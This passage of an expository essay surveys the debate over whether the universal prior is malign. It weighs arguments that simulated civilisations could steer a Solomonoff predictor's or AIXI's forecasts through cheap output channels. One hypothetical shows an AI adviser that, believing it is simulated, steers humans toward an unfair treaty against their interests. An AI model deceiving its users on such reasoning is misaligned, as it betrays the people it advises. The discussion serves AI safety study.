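Christiano answered that the inhabitants don't need to know which program they are in. The same world, including everything they do, occurs in a vast number of programs that differ only in their reading rules. Suppose the inhabitants have worked out that a camera's data so far are x, and they want the predictor to expect a 1 next. They then aim to increase the prior's probability for x followed by 1. Every program that contains them and prints that string adds to that probability, even if most programs that contain them print something else.

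This largely solves the problem of the twins. Suppose x is 0110, so the inhabitants try to send 01101. If the rule prints a 1 for a live cell, the program prints 01101. Its twin reverses every bit and prints 10010. The data rule out the twin at the first bit, so it never gets to predict a 0 after 0110. Christiano agreed that nobody can raise the share of the prior's weight on strings that begin with a 1, or shift any other balance that swapping all the 0s and 1s would reverse. But the inhabitants know x, which breaks the symmetry. They lose one bit by having to guess the code, but the ordinary explanation loses the same bit, because a rule that reads a camera also has a twin.

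The count of 3^80 rules has a similar flaw, because none of those rules reads a camera. A rule that did would need many extra states to find the device and interpret its signal. Christiano therefore compared all the ways of extending a given physics so that it prints something. He arbitrarily supposed that one in 2^1000 of them reads a particular camera on Earth, and that one in 2^600 reads the most energetic events in the universe, which an advanced civilisation could produce and control. On these figures, the civilisation's channel would have a 400-bit advantage over the camera.

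A civilisation can also write for many reading rules at once. Christiano's suggestions include copying the data to a huge number of places, arranging star-sized clumps of matter to spell it out, sending it out as extremely energetic radiation and building a quadrillion cameras. The rules' weights add up, so a thousand 40-bit rules that each print the string together count for about as much as one 30-bit rule. Some rules conflict. A rule that reads a cell every 2,000 ticks gets only every second bit read by a rule that reads it every 1,000 ticks, so one cell cannot send the same message to both. The civilisation can use another cell for the second rule, or choose at random which rule to write for, with probabilities proportional to the rules' weights.

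The inhabitants could not calculate these weights exactly. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that they live inside a computation and the universal prior is uncomputable, so they cannot use it in the strict sense. But they do not need the exact values. There are only about a trillion 40-bit rules, and a civilisation with a good theory of its physics could run them one by one, each for as long as its computing resources allow. It would miss some rules that work only after a very long delay.

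The ordinary explanation gets no comparable help from the people who built the camera, because they did not design it to be easy for a Turing machine to find. The universal prior does not favour data from sensors either. As *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* notes, the observations might just as well come from the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust, so the program needs extra bits to specify that they come from a device attached to a robot or a brain. Christiano saw two advantages for the camera. It exists earlier in history, and less is going on around it, so fewer structures fit a rule such as "find an interesting structure and read it". He judged both effects to be tiny in comparison.

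### Where the two still differ

Cohen accepted that the restrictions on the inhabitants were severe but not total, because some rules need fewer extra states than others, and writing a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere in the world makes the output slightly more likely to contain it. Christiano conceded that the original post had overemphasised the simplest locations, such as the start of a work tape, which a civilisation probably could not control.

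Cohen then compared the civilisation's program with a different one. Since the civilisation might imitate many data streams, its program has to specify which of them is our camera's. Cohen's alternative would need the same bits for this, but has no civilisation in charge of its output. It goes through possible worlds, finds the data streams on which important decisions depend, and prints one of them. The bits that single out our camera therefore cancel, and the comparison is between the length of an instruction to look for important data streams and the length of a program in which a civilisation arises, gains control of a channel and decides to print such streams.

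Christiano objected that "important to somebody's decisions" is difficult to define for a machine. A rule that reads the most frequent pattern in a world, or its most energetic events, seemed much simpler to him, and a civilisation could put its message in either. Cohen thought that the two kinds of search resemble each other, and guessed that their lengths differ by only 8 to 15 bits. Cohen added that a civilisation can control a channel successfully only if the rule translates its signals into bits in the way it expects. If the civilisation has put up many beacons, the rule must also determine which one takes precedence.

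Christiano and Cohen took the discussion no further. Christiano has the stronger case in the original argument, because uncertainty about the output rule reduces the civilisation's weight and the camera's weight alike, and the civilisation can spread its efforts over many rules. Cohen's rival program is harder to dismiss. Nobody has written out either program, so both estimates of the difference rest only on intuition.

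### When the reading starts

The simplest rules for reading the output start at the simulation's first tick. Life appears much later, so by the time a civilisation could reach the channel, the program would already have printed an enormous number of bits that nobody chose. The first bit that disagreed with the camera's data would have eliminated the program. Cohen expected most simple programs that contain life to fail this way.

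A rule that starts late avoids the problem, and it can still be short, because some very large numbers have short descriptions. Suppose a civilisation lasts from tick 10^40 to tick 10^60. This period contains 21 powers of ten and 67 powers of two, and the civilisation can prepare for each of them. The rule is short only if its starting tick has a short description, and an arbitrary tick near 10^40 still takes about 133 bits to specify.

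A rule could instead wait for a trigger, a pattern that would never occur naturally, and start reading once it appears. The civilisation then has as much time as it likes to study its physics and choose its message. The trigger has to be long, or it will appear by chance. If a cell behaves like random noise and the rule checks it 10^30 times before the civilisation reaches it, a given sequence of 100 bits will appear by chance about once. An arbitrary sequence of 150 bits would be safe but would add 150 bits to the program. A sequence with a 1 at every prime-numbered position and a 0 elsewhere takes far fewer bits to describe, however long it is. Alternating 0s and 1s would not work, because natural processes often produce such patterns.

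Some rules need no start time. Christiano imagined a machine that writes output only during a kind of collision too violent to happen in nature. Its output tape would stay blank until somebody built equipment to produce such collisions.

The ordinary explanation has to specify a start time too, because the camera's data begin when someone switches the camera on. Any method that specifies this moment in few bits could also specify the start of a civilisation's message. The civilisation has an advantage because it can begin at a round number or after a distinctive signal, whereas people switch on cameras when it suits them. Late starts therefore probably do not favour the ordinary explanation, although they do reduce the share of the whole prior that civilisations can influence.

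### Channels out of reach or too fast

Xu raises the possibility that the simplest channels are in places a civilisation can never reach. The expansion of space has already put more than nine in ten of the galaxies in the observable universe out of our reach, even at the speed of light. If a rule picks a galaxy at random from the observable universe, the loss is only about four bits. The loss is larger if the universe extends much further, although other civilisations may control the places we cannot reach.

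If life is very rare, the nearest civilisation may be far from any landmark. In the Game of Life nothing travels faster than one cell per tick, so a civilisation that arises 10^50 cells from the centre needs at least 10^50 ticks to get there. A rule that starts late enough allows for this. Debris along the way could be a more serious obstacle, since nobody has shown that a structure in the Game of Life can survive advancing through arbitrary surroundings.

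Following Christiano, Xu replies that unreachable channels count equally against other programs. For example, a rule that reads from the centre of our universe at the first tick does not print a camera's data either. The civilisation needs a channel that is simple compared with the camera, and it doesn't matter if thousands of even simpler channels are beyond its control.

Other channels may be too fast. The simplest interval between readings is one tick, and no machine inside the Game of Life could simulate Earth and work out the camera's next bit in that time. Xu answers that the civilisation can do the computation beforehand, store the results and broadcast them at full speed. But the laws of a world may also limit how quickly anything can change. A glider is a small pattern that moves diagonally across the grid, and designers of large patterns often use streams of gliders to carry signals.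 Two gliders on the same path have to be at least 14 ticks apart. A civilisation that signals with gliders could therefore control a cell that the rule reads every 14 ticks, but not one that it reads every tick. Specifying a longer interval takes perhaps ten more bits, which is few compared with the number needed to find a camera.

A civilisation could also reach some features that it could not control. For example, adding or removing one live cell changes whether the total number of live cells is odd or even. To choose which it is, the inhabitants would have to keep track of every other live cell in the world.

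### A cell and a hard drive

Christiano used the Game of Life to show how much two reading rules can differ. Suppose our physics were a Game of Life on a grid 10^40 cells wide, with atoms made of huge patterns of cells. One rule reads the central cell every million ticks, starting at some round number. The other reads a data set stored on a hard drive on Earth. The figures below are invented and only illustrate what the bits are used for.

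| Part of the rule | Central cell | Patch on a hard drive |
|---|---|---|
| Place | 2 bits | 266 bits to pick one of 10^80 cells |
| Motion | none | 100 bits for the drive's speed in two directions |
| Start time | 15 bits for a round number | 133 bits for an arbitrary tick near 10^40 |
| Interval or spacing | 10 bits | 50 bits for the position of the next patch |
| Code | 1 bit | 200 bits to define magnetisation in terms of cells |
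| Total | 28 bits | about 750 bits |

A hard drive stores each bit as the direction in which a small patch is magnetised. That direction is an average over many atoms, so no single cell holds a bit. To read one, the program has to recognise atoms in the pattern of live and dead cells, determine which way each atom points, and take the average over the right patch. The drive also moves with the planet. A rule that assumed a fixed velocity would lose the drive's position within moments, so a real rule would need some way to follow it.

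To use the central cell, a civilisation would clear the area around it and build a source of gliders nearby. At each reading it would send a glider across the cell for a 1 and nothing for a 0. The million ticks between readings leave plenty of time to prepare each glider. This would be an enormous engineering project, but the program's length does not depend on how much work the inhabitants do.

The civilisation's advantage is smaller than the difference of more than 700 bits, because a search could specify the drive in fewer bits than coordinates would. For example, a program might run through all short methods of reading the world until one produced output with some distinctive property. Christiano accepted that rules of this kind might account for most of the camera's weight. He challenged others to propose a plausible rule that prints a camera's data, and expected to find a simpler one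 that prints something a sophisticated civilisation could control. Cohen's search for important data streams is the closest to a counterexample so far.

### When the world also receives input

In pure prediction, the simulated world receives nothing from the predictor. The bits on its input tape are part of the program or random noise. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, uses a universal prior to choose actions, and the environment programs it considers receive those actions as input. According to *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), AIXI weights and eliminates these programs much as a predictor does, then picks the action with the highest expected total reward under those that remain.

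These programs take the agent's actions as input. In *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018), the program takes the first action and returns the first percept, which consists of an observation and a reward, then takes the second action and returns the second percept, and so on. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) adds the condition that a percept may depend on earlier actions but never on later ones. The actions can go one after another on the machine's input tape, as in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011).

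An environment program that simulates a world therefore needs an input rule as well as a reading rule. The input rule specifies where and when each action enters the world and what physical change represents it. For the ordinary explanation, this means finding the robot's motors and setting their currents, which could take about as many bits as finding the camera. A civilisation could again rely on a simpler arrangement, such as a single cell that the program sets to 0 or 1. Christiano had thought less about this case but would be surprised if it changed the overall picture. A review in the discussion under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* traces the whole problem to these connecting rules. Any agent whose hypotheses refer directly to its own actions and observations needs them, and the reviewer expects civilisations to need shorter rules than the ordinary explanation does.

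The input also changes what the inhabitants can learn. In pure prediction, they can discover their own laws of physics, estimate which reading rules are short, and simulate other worlds to see who might use a universal prior, but they never get feedback on whether a message has reached anyone. With an input rule, they might notice events that their physics does not predict, always in the same place. If they had simulated the agent, they could compare those events with the actions it would take after receiving the percepts they had sent. A hundred binary choices would all match by chance with probability 2^-100. A match would show them how the actions are encoded and confirm that the output channel works, which is the evidence that Cohen said inhabitants could never have.

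The inhabitants still could not be sure that the agent had really taken those actions. AIXI compares its options by calculating what each environment program would return for every possible sequence of future actions, including those it never carries out. The inhabitants would see the same events in either case.

For pure prediction, the civilisation can prepare a single stream of data in advance. Interaction is harder in this respect, because an agent with ten possible actions could produce 10^100 different sequences of actions in a hundred steps, far too many to prepare for one by one. The civilisation therefore has to compute each percept after the action arrives, and the reading rule must leave enough time between an action and the next percept. A long wait adds few bits to the program, because the next action stays on the input tape until the program reads it.

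## Whether civilisations would know of the channel and choose to use it

A civilisation that could control its world's output channel might never think of doing so, or might decide that it had better things to do. It has a reason to try only if it accepts all of the following:

- its physics is simple, so programs that contain its world have appreciable weight in some version of the universal prior;
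- somebody uses such a version of the prior, or at least reasons about it;
- that user relies on the prior for decisions that matter;
- influence over those decisions is worth the cost.

In the 2021 exchange with Cohen, Christiano told a story about how this might happen, though he warned that it was not especially realistic. A civilisation spreads through its universe, completes its physics and discovers that the laws amount to a Turing machine with 22 states. It has also simulated a vast number of other civilisations and found that perhaps one in a million defines a universal prior in terms of Turing machines. The inhabitants see nothing profound in Turing machines and regard them as a by-product of how some species develop computer science. So when their own physics turns out to be a very small Turing machine, they take this as a clue that they may exist only in somebody's reasoning about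 a universal prior. The clue is not decisive, because other simple structures could give rise to the same physics. They then spend a billion billion years working out who uses such priors and for what.

Only a small fraction of civilisations needs to get this far. If nine in ten never find a simple description of their physics, the loss is only about 3 bits. Christiano pointed out that sceptics need either one obstacle that stops nearly every civilisation or a long series of separate ones. Ten independent obstacles that each stopped nine civilisations in ten would produce a total loss of about 33 bits.

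In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu illustrates the motive with a predictor that uses the prior to decide which program to write and run next. A civilisation that controlled the prediction could have itself written into existence in the predictor's universe, with access to new resources. This appeals only to civilisations whose goals extend beyond their own universe.

Cohen thought survival would be a much more common motive. Inhabitants who believed that somebody was running their world for its predictions would expect to be switched off after the first wrong one, so most would want the output to stay accurate. Christiano answered that nobody runs all the programs in a universal prior. A program's output is a mathematical fact whether or not anyone computes it, so a wrong prediction would not get the inhabitants switched off. They might still mistakenly believe that it would, and that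 belief would deter them from deliberate errors just as well.

### Wyeth's obstacles

Wyeth, who studies universal induction, initially rejected Christiano's argument but partly changed position in 2025. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth accepts that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but lists several requirements for both worlds.

| World | Requirement | Why it could fail |
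|---|---|---|
| Civilisation's | Simple laws | Complicated laws would reduce its weight |
| Civilisation's | Intelligence that evolves | A program that had to define intelligence could use the definition to find the predictor directly |
| Civilisation's | Fairly rapid evolution | A very late time may take many bits to specify |
| Civilisation's | A strong interest in influencing other universes | Wyeth suspects that this interest rests on a philosophical mistake |
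| Civilisation's | Plenty of computing power | It has to simulate the predictor's world |
| Civilisation's | Possibly, coordination with rival civilisations | None of them can compute the prior, so they may be unable to reason about one another |
| Predictor's | Computable and preferably simple laws | Otherwise the civilisation needs far more simulations |
| Predictor's | An ability to reason about the civilisation | The predictor can probably do this only approximately |

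Wyeth did not estimate how many bits any of these would add. If the eight were independent and each had a probability of one half, they would add 8 bits in all. At one in a thousand each, they would add about 80. The difference could determine whether the civilisation or the ordinary explanation has more weight. The requirement of rapid evolution looks the least serious, since some very late times have short descriptions.

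Wyeth also argued that the civilisation loses weight as time passes. A civilisation that wanted to interfere would wait for a pivotal moment, and Wyeth expected such moments to have short descriptions. Fewer than 2^(k+1) moments have descriptions of k bits or less, so moments with short descriptions become rarer as history goes on. After many of them pass without interference, a predictor should eventually predict that nobody will interfere. But description lengths grow so slowly that interference could remain a concern for many years. Wyeth guessed that the universal prior is probably not dangerous in practice.

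### What the attempt would cost

A commenter on Christiano's original post argued that the calculations alone might deter a civilisation from using the channel. It would have to simulate many kinds of universe, decide which ones it cared about, find the predictors in them, and study its own universe to choose its output channels. It would then share its influence with rivals that wanted different things. The commenter thought it might prefer to spend its computing power on something it valued directly, such as simulating happy copies of its own members.

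Christiano replied that a civilisation can do the calculations once and broadcast the results through many channels. Xu adds that the effort required is roughly fixed, while a civilisation could influence many universes. Some universes also have far more computing power than others, and their inhabitants might find it easy to study simpler ones.

If the camera's next bits depend on small details of the past, a civilisation has to simulate that past exactly, or it will eventually print a wrong bit, which eliminates its program. Christiano considered this the hardest part of the task. This difficulty does not protect a predictor that only reasons about the prior, because such a predictor cannot check the details any better than the civilisation can. But Christiano conceded that it might make the actual prior harmless after conditioning on real data.

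Rival civilisations might also cancel out each other's influence. If a hundred civilisations with equal weight want different things from the same decision, each might expect to achieve nothing and give up. Xu doubts that this would happen often, because weight falls exponentially with description length, so one simple world may outweigh all the others, and because civilisations with different values will often care about different decisions. Even a hundred equal rivals could each try with a probability of 1%, which would give each of them a hundredth of the resources on average. Christiano expects rivals to strike bargains early in their history to avoid wasting effort on competition.

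Christiano also argued that competition cannot keep the prior free of influence. If few civilisations try to influence it, each has much to gain, which encourages others to try. If so many try that the gains are small, they already control most of the relevant weight. This argument works as long as somebody uses the prior to make decisions.

### Acting with a small probability

A civilisation can reduce its expected loss by leaving the attempt to chance. Suppose it rolls a hundred-sided die and goes ahead only on a 1. The same civilisation occurs in many programs that differ in their random events, so about one copy in a hundred goes ahead. This reduces the expected loss by 99% and the civilisation's weight by log₂ 100, or about 7 bits.

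Christiano argued that the lost weight may hardly matter. Suppose the civilisation's programs would have a thousand times the weight of the ordinary explanation if every copy acted. Their share of the combined weight would then be 1000/1001, or 99.9%. If only half the copies act, the odds fall to 500 to one and the share to 99.8%. More generally, if the civilisation's full advantage is A and it acts with probability p, its share is Ap/(Ap + 1).

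| Probability of acting | Bits lost | Odds against the ordinary explanation | Civilisation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 1/2 | 1 | 500 to 1 | 99.8% |
| 1/100 | 6.6 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 1/1,000 | 10 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1/10,000 | 13.3 | 1 to 10 | 9.1% |

Cohen objected that this replaces reasoned choice with chance. Someone who thinks a $100 pair of shoes is too expensive gains nothing by buying it with a probability of 1%, because the expected price and the chance of getting the shoes both fall by a factor of 100. Christiano's civilisation relies on chance twice, when it decides whether to try and when it guesses which reading rule to write for. Christiano counts the loss each time as only a few bits. Cohen thought that by the end of the story, the inhabitants' rationality explained almost nothing about their behaviour.

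Christiano replied that influence, unlike the chance of getting the shoes, is not proportional to the probability of acting, because the predictor's forecast depends on the ratio between the weights of rival explanations. A civilisation with a thousandfold advantage over rival explanations can cut its probability of acting to 1% and still keep nine-tenths of its influence.

Christiano acknowledged that this argument fails if other civilisations are competing for the same prediction or if some other explanation is much stronger. Suppose a rival with the same thousandfold advantage always acts. A civilisation that reduces its own probability of acting from 100% to 1% then sees its share fall from about 50% to about 1%. Its share also falls nearly in proportion to its probability of acting if the ordinary explanation has the thousandfold advantage. A civilisation, or a group of cooperating civilisations,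 therefore loses little by leaving the attempt to chance only if it would otherwise have far more weight than it needs. Cohen estimated the decisions to try and then to mislead at 20 bits in total, or about one civilisation in a million, which Christiano found surprisingly low but not indefensible.

### Studying a prior that nobody can compute

To know what to print, the inhabitants have to find out who uses the universal prior. In 2024 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that they cannot do this in the way usually described, because the prior is uncomputable and a simulated civilisation can therefore never simulate anyone who uses it exactly. Any predictor it finds in its simulations must be using an approximation.

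The civilisation's behaviour affects the exact prior, because its world is among the programs in the sum, but it may not affect an approximation. One way to approximate M(x) is to run the first N programs for N steps each, add up the weights of those that have printed x, then repeat with a larger N. The total rises towards the true value, but there is no general way to calculate how far below it the total still is. A slow program contributes nothing until N is large enough for it to finish printing x.

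Any practical method has to leave out programs that take too long to run, and its designers might give more weight to the faster programs among those that remain. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objected that the universal prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, and proposed a computable alternative based on the fastest way of producing the data. A program that simulates an entire universe, waits for life to appear and only then starts to print is simple but extraordinarily slow. According to nostalgebraist, the inhabitants of such a universe can therefore influence the universal prior, which they cannot study, but not the priors that they can study.

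A civilisation that simulates the predictor may also learn too late how its output is used. Suppose the predictor's method runs many programs, including the one for the civilisation's own world. The simulation then contains a copy of the civilisation, which runs a simulation containing another copy, and so on. At every level, most of the computation goes to irrelevant galaxies and programs, so each copy lags far behind the one outside it. By the time the simulated predictor reads the first inner copy's output, the outer civilisation has long passed that moment in its own history and can no longer choose what to print. The inhabitants might avoid this by forecasting what the predictor will do instead of waiting for the simulation to get there. nostalgebraist thought that they could reasonably guess that an output channel used once would be used again, but that choosing the best output would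 require forecasting events in the predictor's world over a very long period.

The delay is less serious while the civilisation is only imitating the camera, because it has to simulate the camera's surroundings, but not its own inner copy, to print what the camera records. It can usually assume that the predictor's forecasts so far have been accurate. The inner copy matters when the civilisation has to work out how the predictor will react to a departure from the data.

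### Reasoning without simulation

People who disagreed with nostalgebraist replied that it takes much less computing power to understand a procedure than to run it. One compared the civilisation to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess which signals the government trusts and where the other nine are weak, without creating copies of the government and the ten experts. Another commenter objected that the other nine can make the same guesses, so the expert has to reason about their reasoning too. The first answered that this is true of any game in which the players move at the same time, and that some people are still better at such games than others.

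A second comparison was with a group of people who have to find the volume of a pyramid from different information. For example, one knows the height and the angles at the tip of two faces, while another knows the areas of all the faces. Anyone good at geometry can work out which of the others have enough information for an exact answer, without knowing how their minds work. Inhabitants of a simulated world might similarly work out which simple worlds are common, what kinds of beings live in them and how competent beings would behave, and then shift the overall distribution in their own favour. The commenter who suggested this called it speculative and knew of no proof that it was possible. The geometric reasoning also depends on assuming that nobody makes mistakes, whereas a real predictor's approximation may have arbitrary features that no general reasoning would reveal.

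The argument about fast programs has weaknesses too. Physicists judge a theory by its simplicity, even if its equations would take an astronomically long time to solve exactly, and use separate approximations to work out its consequences. A predictor that reasoned about the universal prior in this way could give weight to slow worlds without running them. A predictor with far more computing power than we have could also run all programs below some length for enough steps to include worlds with civilisations. The inhabitants of those worlds would then have to understand a predictor that they are much too small to simulate.

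The argument about civilisations works only if predicting roughly how somebody will use the prior is much easier than using it. Such gaps are common in computing, where different methods often solve the same problem at very different speeds. But no one has shown that the gap exists for a program that is itself among those the prior weighs.

### Reflective oracles

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano introduced the reflective oracle, a mathematical device that allows programs to reason exactly about systems that include themselves. An oracle here is an imaginary black box that answers questions no program could settle. A program can ask a reflective oracle whether some randomised program, which may consult the same oracle, prints a 1 with probability greater than p. For programs that always halt, the oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below,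 and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

The random answers prevent contradictions. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether its own probability of printing a 1 is greater than one half, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes would make that probability zero, and always answering no would make it one, so either answer would be false. The only consistent solution, or fixed point, is for the oracle to answer at random and the program to print a 1 exactly half the time. A program that prints 1 for yes and 0 for no has three fixed points: it can always print 1, always print 0, or print each half the time.

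If the programs in a universal prior could consult such an oracle, their inhabitants could reason about a prior that included their own world. One critic doubted that they could use this to send a message. If they looked up their own predicted output and tried to defy it, the fixed point would be random noise. If they cooperated, there could be many fixed points, and the theory does not determine which one the oracle would choose.

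A defender of Christiano's argument replied that a choice among a few fixed points can still convey a lot of information. If a civilisation could send 2^100 messages and only two were fixed points, knowing which two would narrow down the message by 99 bits. The critic then suggested that the oracle can give information only about events that do not depend on its answers. The defender pointed out that in ordinary game theory, each player's choice depends on the others', yet an equilibrium can still rule out most choices. The critic accepted this but said the question needed a proper mathematical model, which neither of them had.

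### Whether small errors stay small

Real inhabitants would have no oracle, so they would have to use approximations. Christiano's defenders treat the oracle as an ordinary idealisation. They assume that competent inhabitants approximate the prior well and then correct for any errors that turn out to matter. nostalgebraist replied that any error, however small, completely changes some problems.

Mathematicians call these singular perturbation problems. The equation εx² + x = 1 is a simple example. When ε is zero, its only solution is x = 1. When ε is one in a million, it has one solution near 1 and another near minus one million. The second solution moves further away as ε gets smaller, so studying the equation with ε set to zero would not reveal it.

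nostalgebraist thought that self-reference makes the universal prior a problem of this kind. If the inhabitants had access to the exact prior, the prior inside their world would be the same as the one outside, and there would be only one object to study. If they have an approximation, the worlds inside it contain a cruder approximation, which contains a cruder one still. What happens at the top depends on the whole series. Even if each level adds an error of only 1%, a hundred levels might add up to an error as large as the thing being approximated. There is also no guarantee that the error at the first level is small, since no single program can approximate the universal prior as closely as one likes.

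The defender agreed that Christiano's argument would fail if the problem were singular, but thought it probably was not. A chess program has to account for what its opponent will do, which depends on what the opponent expects the program to do, and so on. Some successful programs cut this short by assuming that both sides will play randomly after a certain point. This crude assumption does little harm because it affects the current move only through many intermediate steps.

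The disagreement therefore depends on how strongly each level affects the one above it. If every level introduces an error of 1% and passes on half the error from the level below, the total never exceeds 2%, however many levels there are. If every level doubles the error from below, a 1% error grows large enough within ten levels to make the prediction useless. Forecasting a camera's data probably belongs to the first case, because most of what a camera records has nothing to do with anyone's beliefs about the universal prior. Deciding how to mislead a predictor that expects to be misled may belong to the second.

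### The link between the choice and the prediction

Even inhabitants who knew all about the predictor would need some reason to think their choice affected it. If the predictor runs the program that contains them, they have one, because it computes what they write and includes it in the forecast. But Christiano had in mind a predictor that only reasons about what the universal prior contains. Nothing the inhabitants do can reach that predictor, and its forecast depends on what it believes such inhabitants would do.

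Decision theorists disagree about whether this gives the inhabitants a reason to act. Causal decision theorists judge an action by its effects, and here there are none. Functional decision theorists treat a choice as the result of a reasoning process that somebody else may be modelling accurately. If the inhabitants' reasoning leads them to write the message, anyone who models that reasoning accurately will predict that they write it. The argument fails if no civilisations think this way, and Christiano accepted that if only a small fraction do, the others contribute nothing and the total weight falls accordingly.

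Christiano suggested a version that does not depend on this dispute. A predictor could simulate only a civilisation's early history, to see whether the civilisation commits to influencing the prior later. A young civilisation that might be in such a simulation would have an ordinary causal reason to commit, because doing so could affect the predictor's forecast. It would also need a way to bind its descendants, who would know that the simulation was over.

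How the predictor makes decisions also matters. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case*, Matolcsi imagines an AI adviser that humans ask whether to fight their alien neighbours or accept an unfair treaty. The adviser reasons that it is probably in a simulation, because many civilisations could simulate this moment using few resources. It also reasons that the simulators probably have values closer to the aliens' and will make a good outcome follow the treaty. It therefore forecasts that humanity's president will be happier with the treaty, although humans would easily have won the war.

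Matolcsi thinks the biggest mistake was to ask for probabilities without weighing what was at stake. Suppose there are a million simulated copies of the decision for every real one, but the real one controls a billion times as much as each copy. Weighted by stakes, the real decision counts for a thousand times as much as all the copies together. Simulators have little to gain from anyone who decides this way. However, weighing stakes requires already knowing what is valuable. An AI system still learning its users' values from data might get those values wrong if it believed that simulators were producing the data.

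Readers of Wyeth's post argued over whether a better decision theory alone could protect the predictor. One reasoned that simulators would simulate only predictors that give in, so a predictor that never gives in has no reason to believe that anyone is simulating it. Others answered that a decision theory has to start from beliefs, and that if the prior implies that most actions will lead to disaster, the predictor treats this as a fact about the world and has no independent grounds for dismissing it. Their answer is convincing for a device that only calculates conditional probabilities. A more reflective predictor might be able to commit to refusing, but this would deter a civilisation only if the civilisation could foresee it.

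### If everyone reasons the same way

nostalgebraist offered another reason why civilisations might hold back. Suppose the users of the prior are themselves inhabitants of computable worlds who want to know which world they are in. The civilisations that could distort the prior are then in the same position as their victims. They would be spending resources to make the prior less reliable for beings like themselves. If they all reason alike, a civilisation that decides to deceive others is in effect deciding that others will deceive it. All of them would do better to leave the prior alone, in which case everyone could safely use it.

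The civilisations would have little influence on the prior only if almost all of them refrained from using the channel. With the thousandfold advantage in Christiano's example, they would have as much weight as the ordinary explanation even if only one in a thousand acted. nostalgebraist argued that a single defector gains nothing if everyone else reasons only about general tendencies and never examines individual worlds. That may be true of a predictor that relies on abstract reasoning, but the exact prior includes every program, including those in which a civilisation defects. A civilisation that has no use for the prior also loses nothing by distorting it.

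Another participant in the discussion agreed that there might be no deception, but for the opposite reason. Competent predictors would realise that others could distort the prior, and would rely on it only after filtering out suspicious worlds. Civilisations would then have nobody to influence and no reason to try. The participant allowed that there might be whole worlds of powerful predictors who never think of this danger, and these would still be worth influencing.

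Universal distrust may not be stable either. If civilisations stopped trying to influence the prior because nobody used it, it would become safe, and predictors would have a reason to use it again. As more of them did, influencing it would become valuable again. The likely result is a balance in which some predictors use the prior and some civilisations try to influence it.

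## What simulated civilisations would value compared with humans

A civilisation that controls people's predictions does little harm if it wants the same things they do. No two humans want exactly the same things, so a civilisation from another world would almost certainly differ from us to some extent. There are two ways to measure how much.

There are two ways to measure how far a civilisation's values differ from ours. The first is to take many pairs of possible outcomes and count how often humans and the civilisation prefer different ones. The second is to ask how much of the value humans could have attained, by human standards, would remain if the civilisation got its way. The two measures can give very different answers. Humans and the civilisation might agree on 99 pairs in 100, because nearly everyone prefers health to disease and plenty to ruin, but disagree completely about the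 best use of a galaxy. If the civilisation were powerful enough to carry out its first choice, the result might have little value by human standards.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the long-term future might go, measures a future's share of attainable value on a scale where human extinction is 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly achieve is 1. A future has a value of 0.3 if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 30% chance of that best future and a 70% chance of extinction. Futures worse than extinction have negative values.

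### Two goods, added or multiplied

Suppose humans value two goods, A and B (such as pleasure and knowledge), and another civilisation values only A. The civilisation has 100 units of resources, each of which can produce one unit of either good, and it spends them all on A. The table shows how much of the attainable human value this achieves, where a and b are the amounts of the two goods.

| Human value | Best split for humans | Share left if everything goes to A | Share left if 10% goes to B |
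|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | any | 100% | 100% |
| √a + √b | 50 of each | 71% | 89% |
| a × b | 50 of each | 0% | 36% |

In the first row, the goods are perfect substitutes, so humans lose nothing. In the second, human value is still a sum, but each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. Humans get 10 (√100) when they could have had about 14.1 (2 × √50). In the third, human value is a product, so a world full of pleasure but without any knowledge is worth no more to humans than an empty one.

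The civilisation is not hostile to humans in any of the three cases. If two outcomes contain the same positive amount of B, humans and the civilisation both prefer the one with more A. The last column shows what happens if the civilisation values B slightly, or if somebody persuades it to make a small concession. In the third row, either change turns a total loss into a partial one.

When value is the product of several goods, shortfalls in each good reduce it much more as the number of goods grows. Forethought considers a future whose value is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, each averages 0.5, but the expected product is only 1/32, or about 3%. Three-quarters of such futures have a value below 0.034. Even one bad factor can make the product very small. If five factors are all above 0.85 and a sixth is 0.03,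 the product is about 0.02. But a civilisation that scored 0.9 on each of five factors would preserve 59% of the value.

Whether human value is more like a sum or a product is a matter of judgement. An example from Forethought favours the product. A person whose life goes well in every respect except for severe depression or chronic pain may have an overall wellbeing closer to that of an average life than an excellent one. But many people would say that a happy, free society without music had lost something valuable, but not everything.

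Humans might also waste most of the attainable value. The philosopher William MacAskill once estimated that the expected value of the future, if we survive, was less than 1% of what it could be, and later raised this to 5–10%. If humans would achieve 7% on average and some other civilisation would leave us 2%, we would lose 5% of the attainable value to that civilisation, rather than 98%.

### What natural selection would repeat

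The best reason to expect some overlap between their values and ours is that natural selection probably operates in other worlds too. The biologist Samuel Levin and three colleagues at Oxford argued that natural selection must have shaped any alien that appears designed for a purpose, or whoever designed that alien. Selection does not require DNA, carbon or a planet. Nautilus' *Life Beyond Human Has to Play by the Rules* (2021) presents a zoologist's similar argument that complex life everywhere depends on natural selection.

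Levin and colleagues also predict that complex aliens will consist of parts within parts, with something at each level that aligns the parts' interests. They base this on the history of life on Earth, where complexity increased greatly a few times when things that had reproduced separately began to reproduce only together. Genes joined into genomes, cells into bodies, and insects into colonies. Each of these transitions required the parts to have almost no conflicting interests. A human body achieves this by growing from a single cell, so that all its cells carry the same genes and a liver cell gains nothing by competing with a sperm cell. The prediction is about anatomy and is little evidence about values, since a tiger's cells cooperate as well as ours do but tigers don't share our values.

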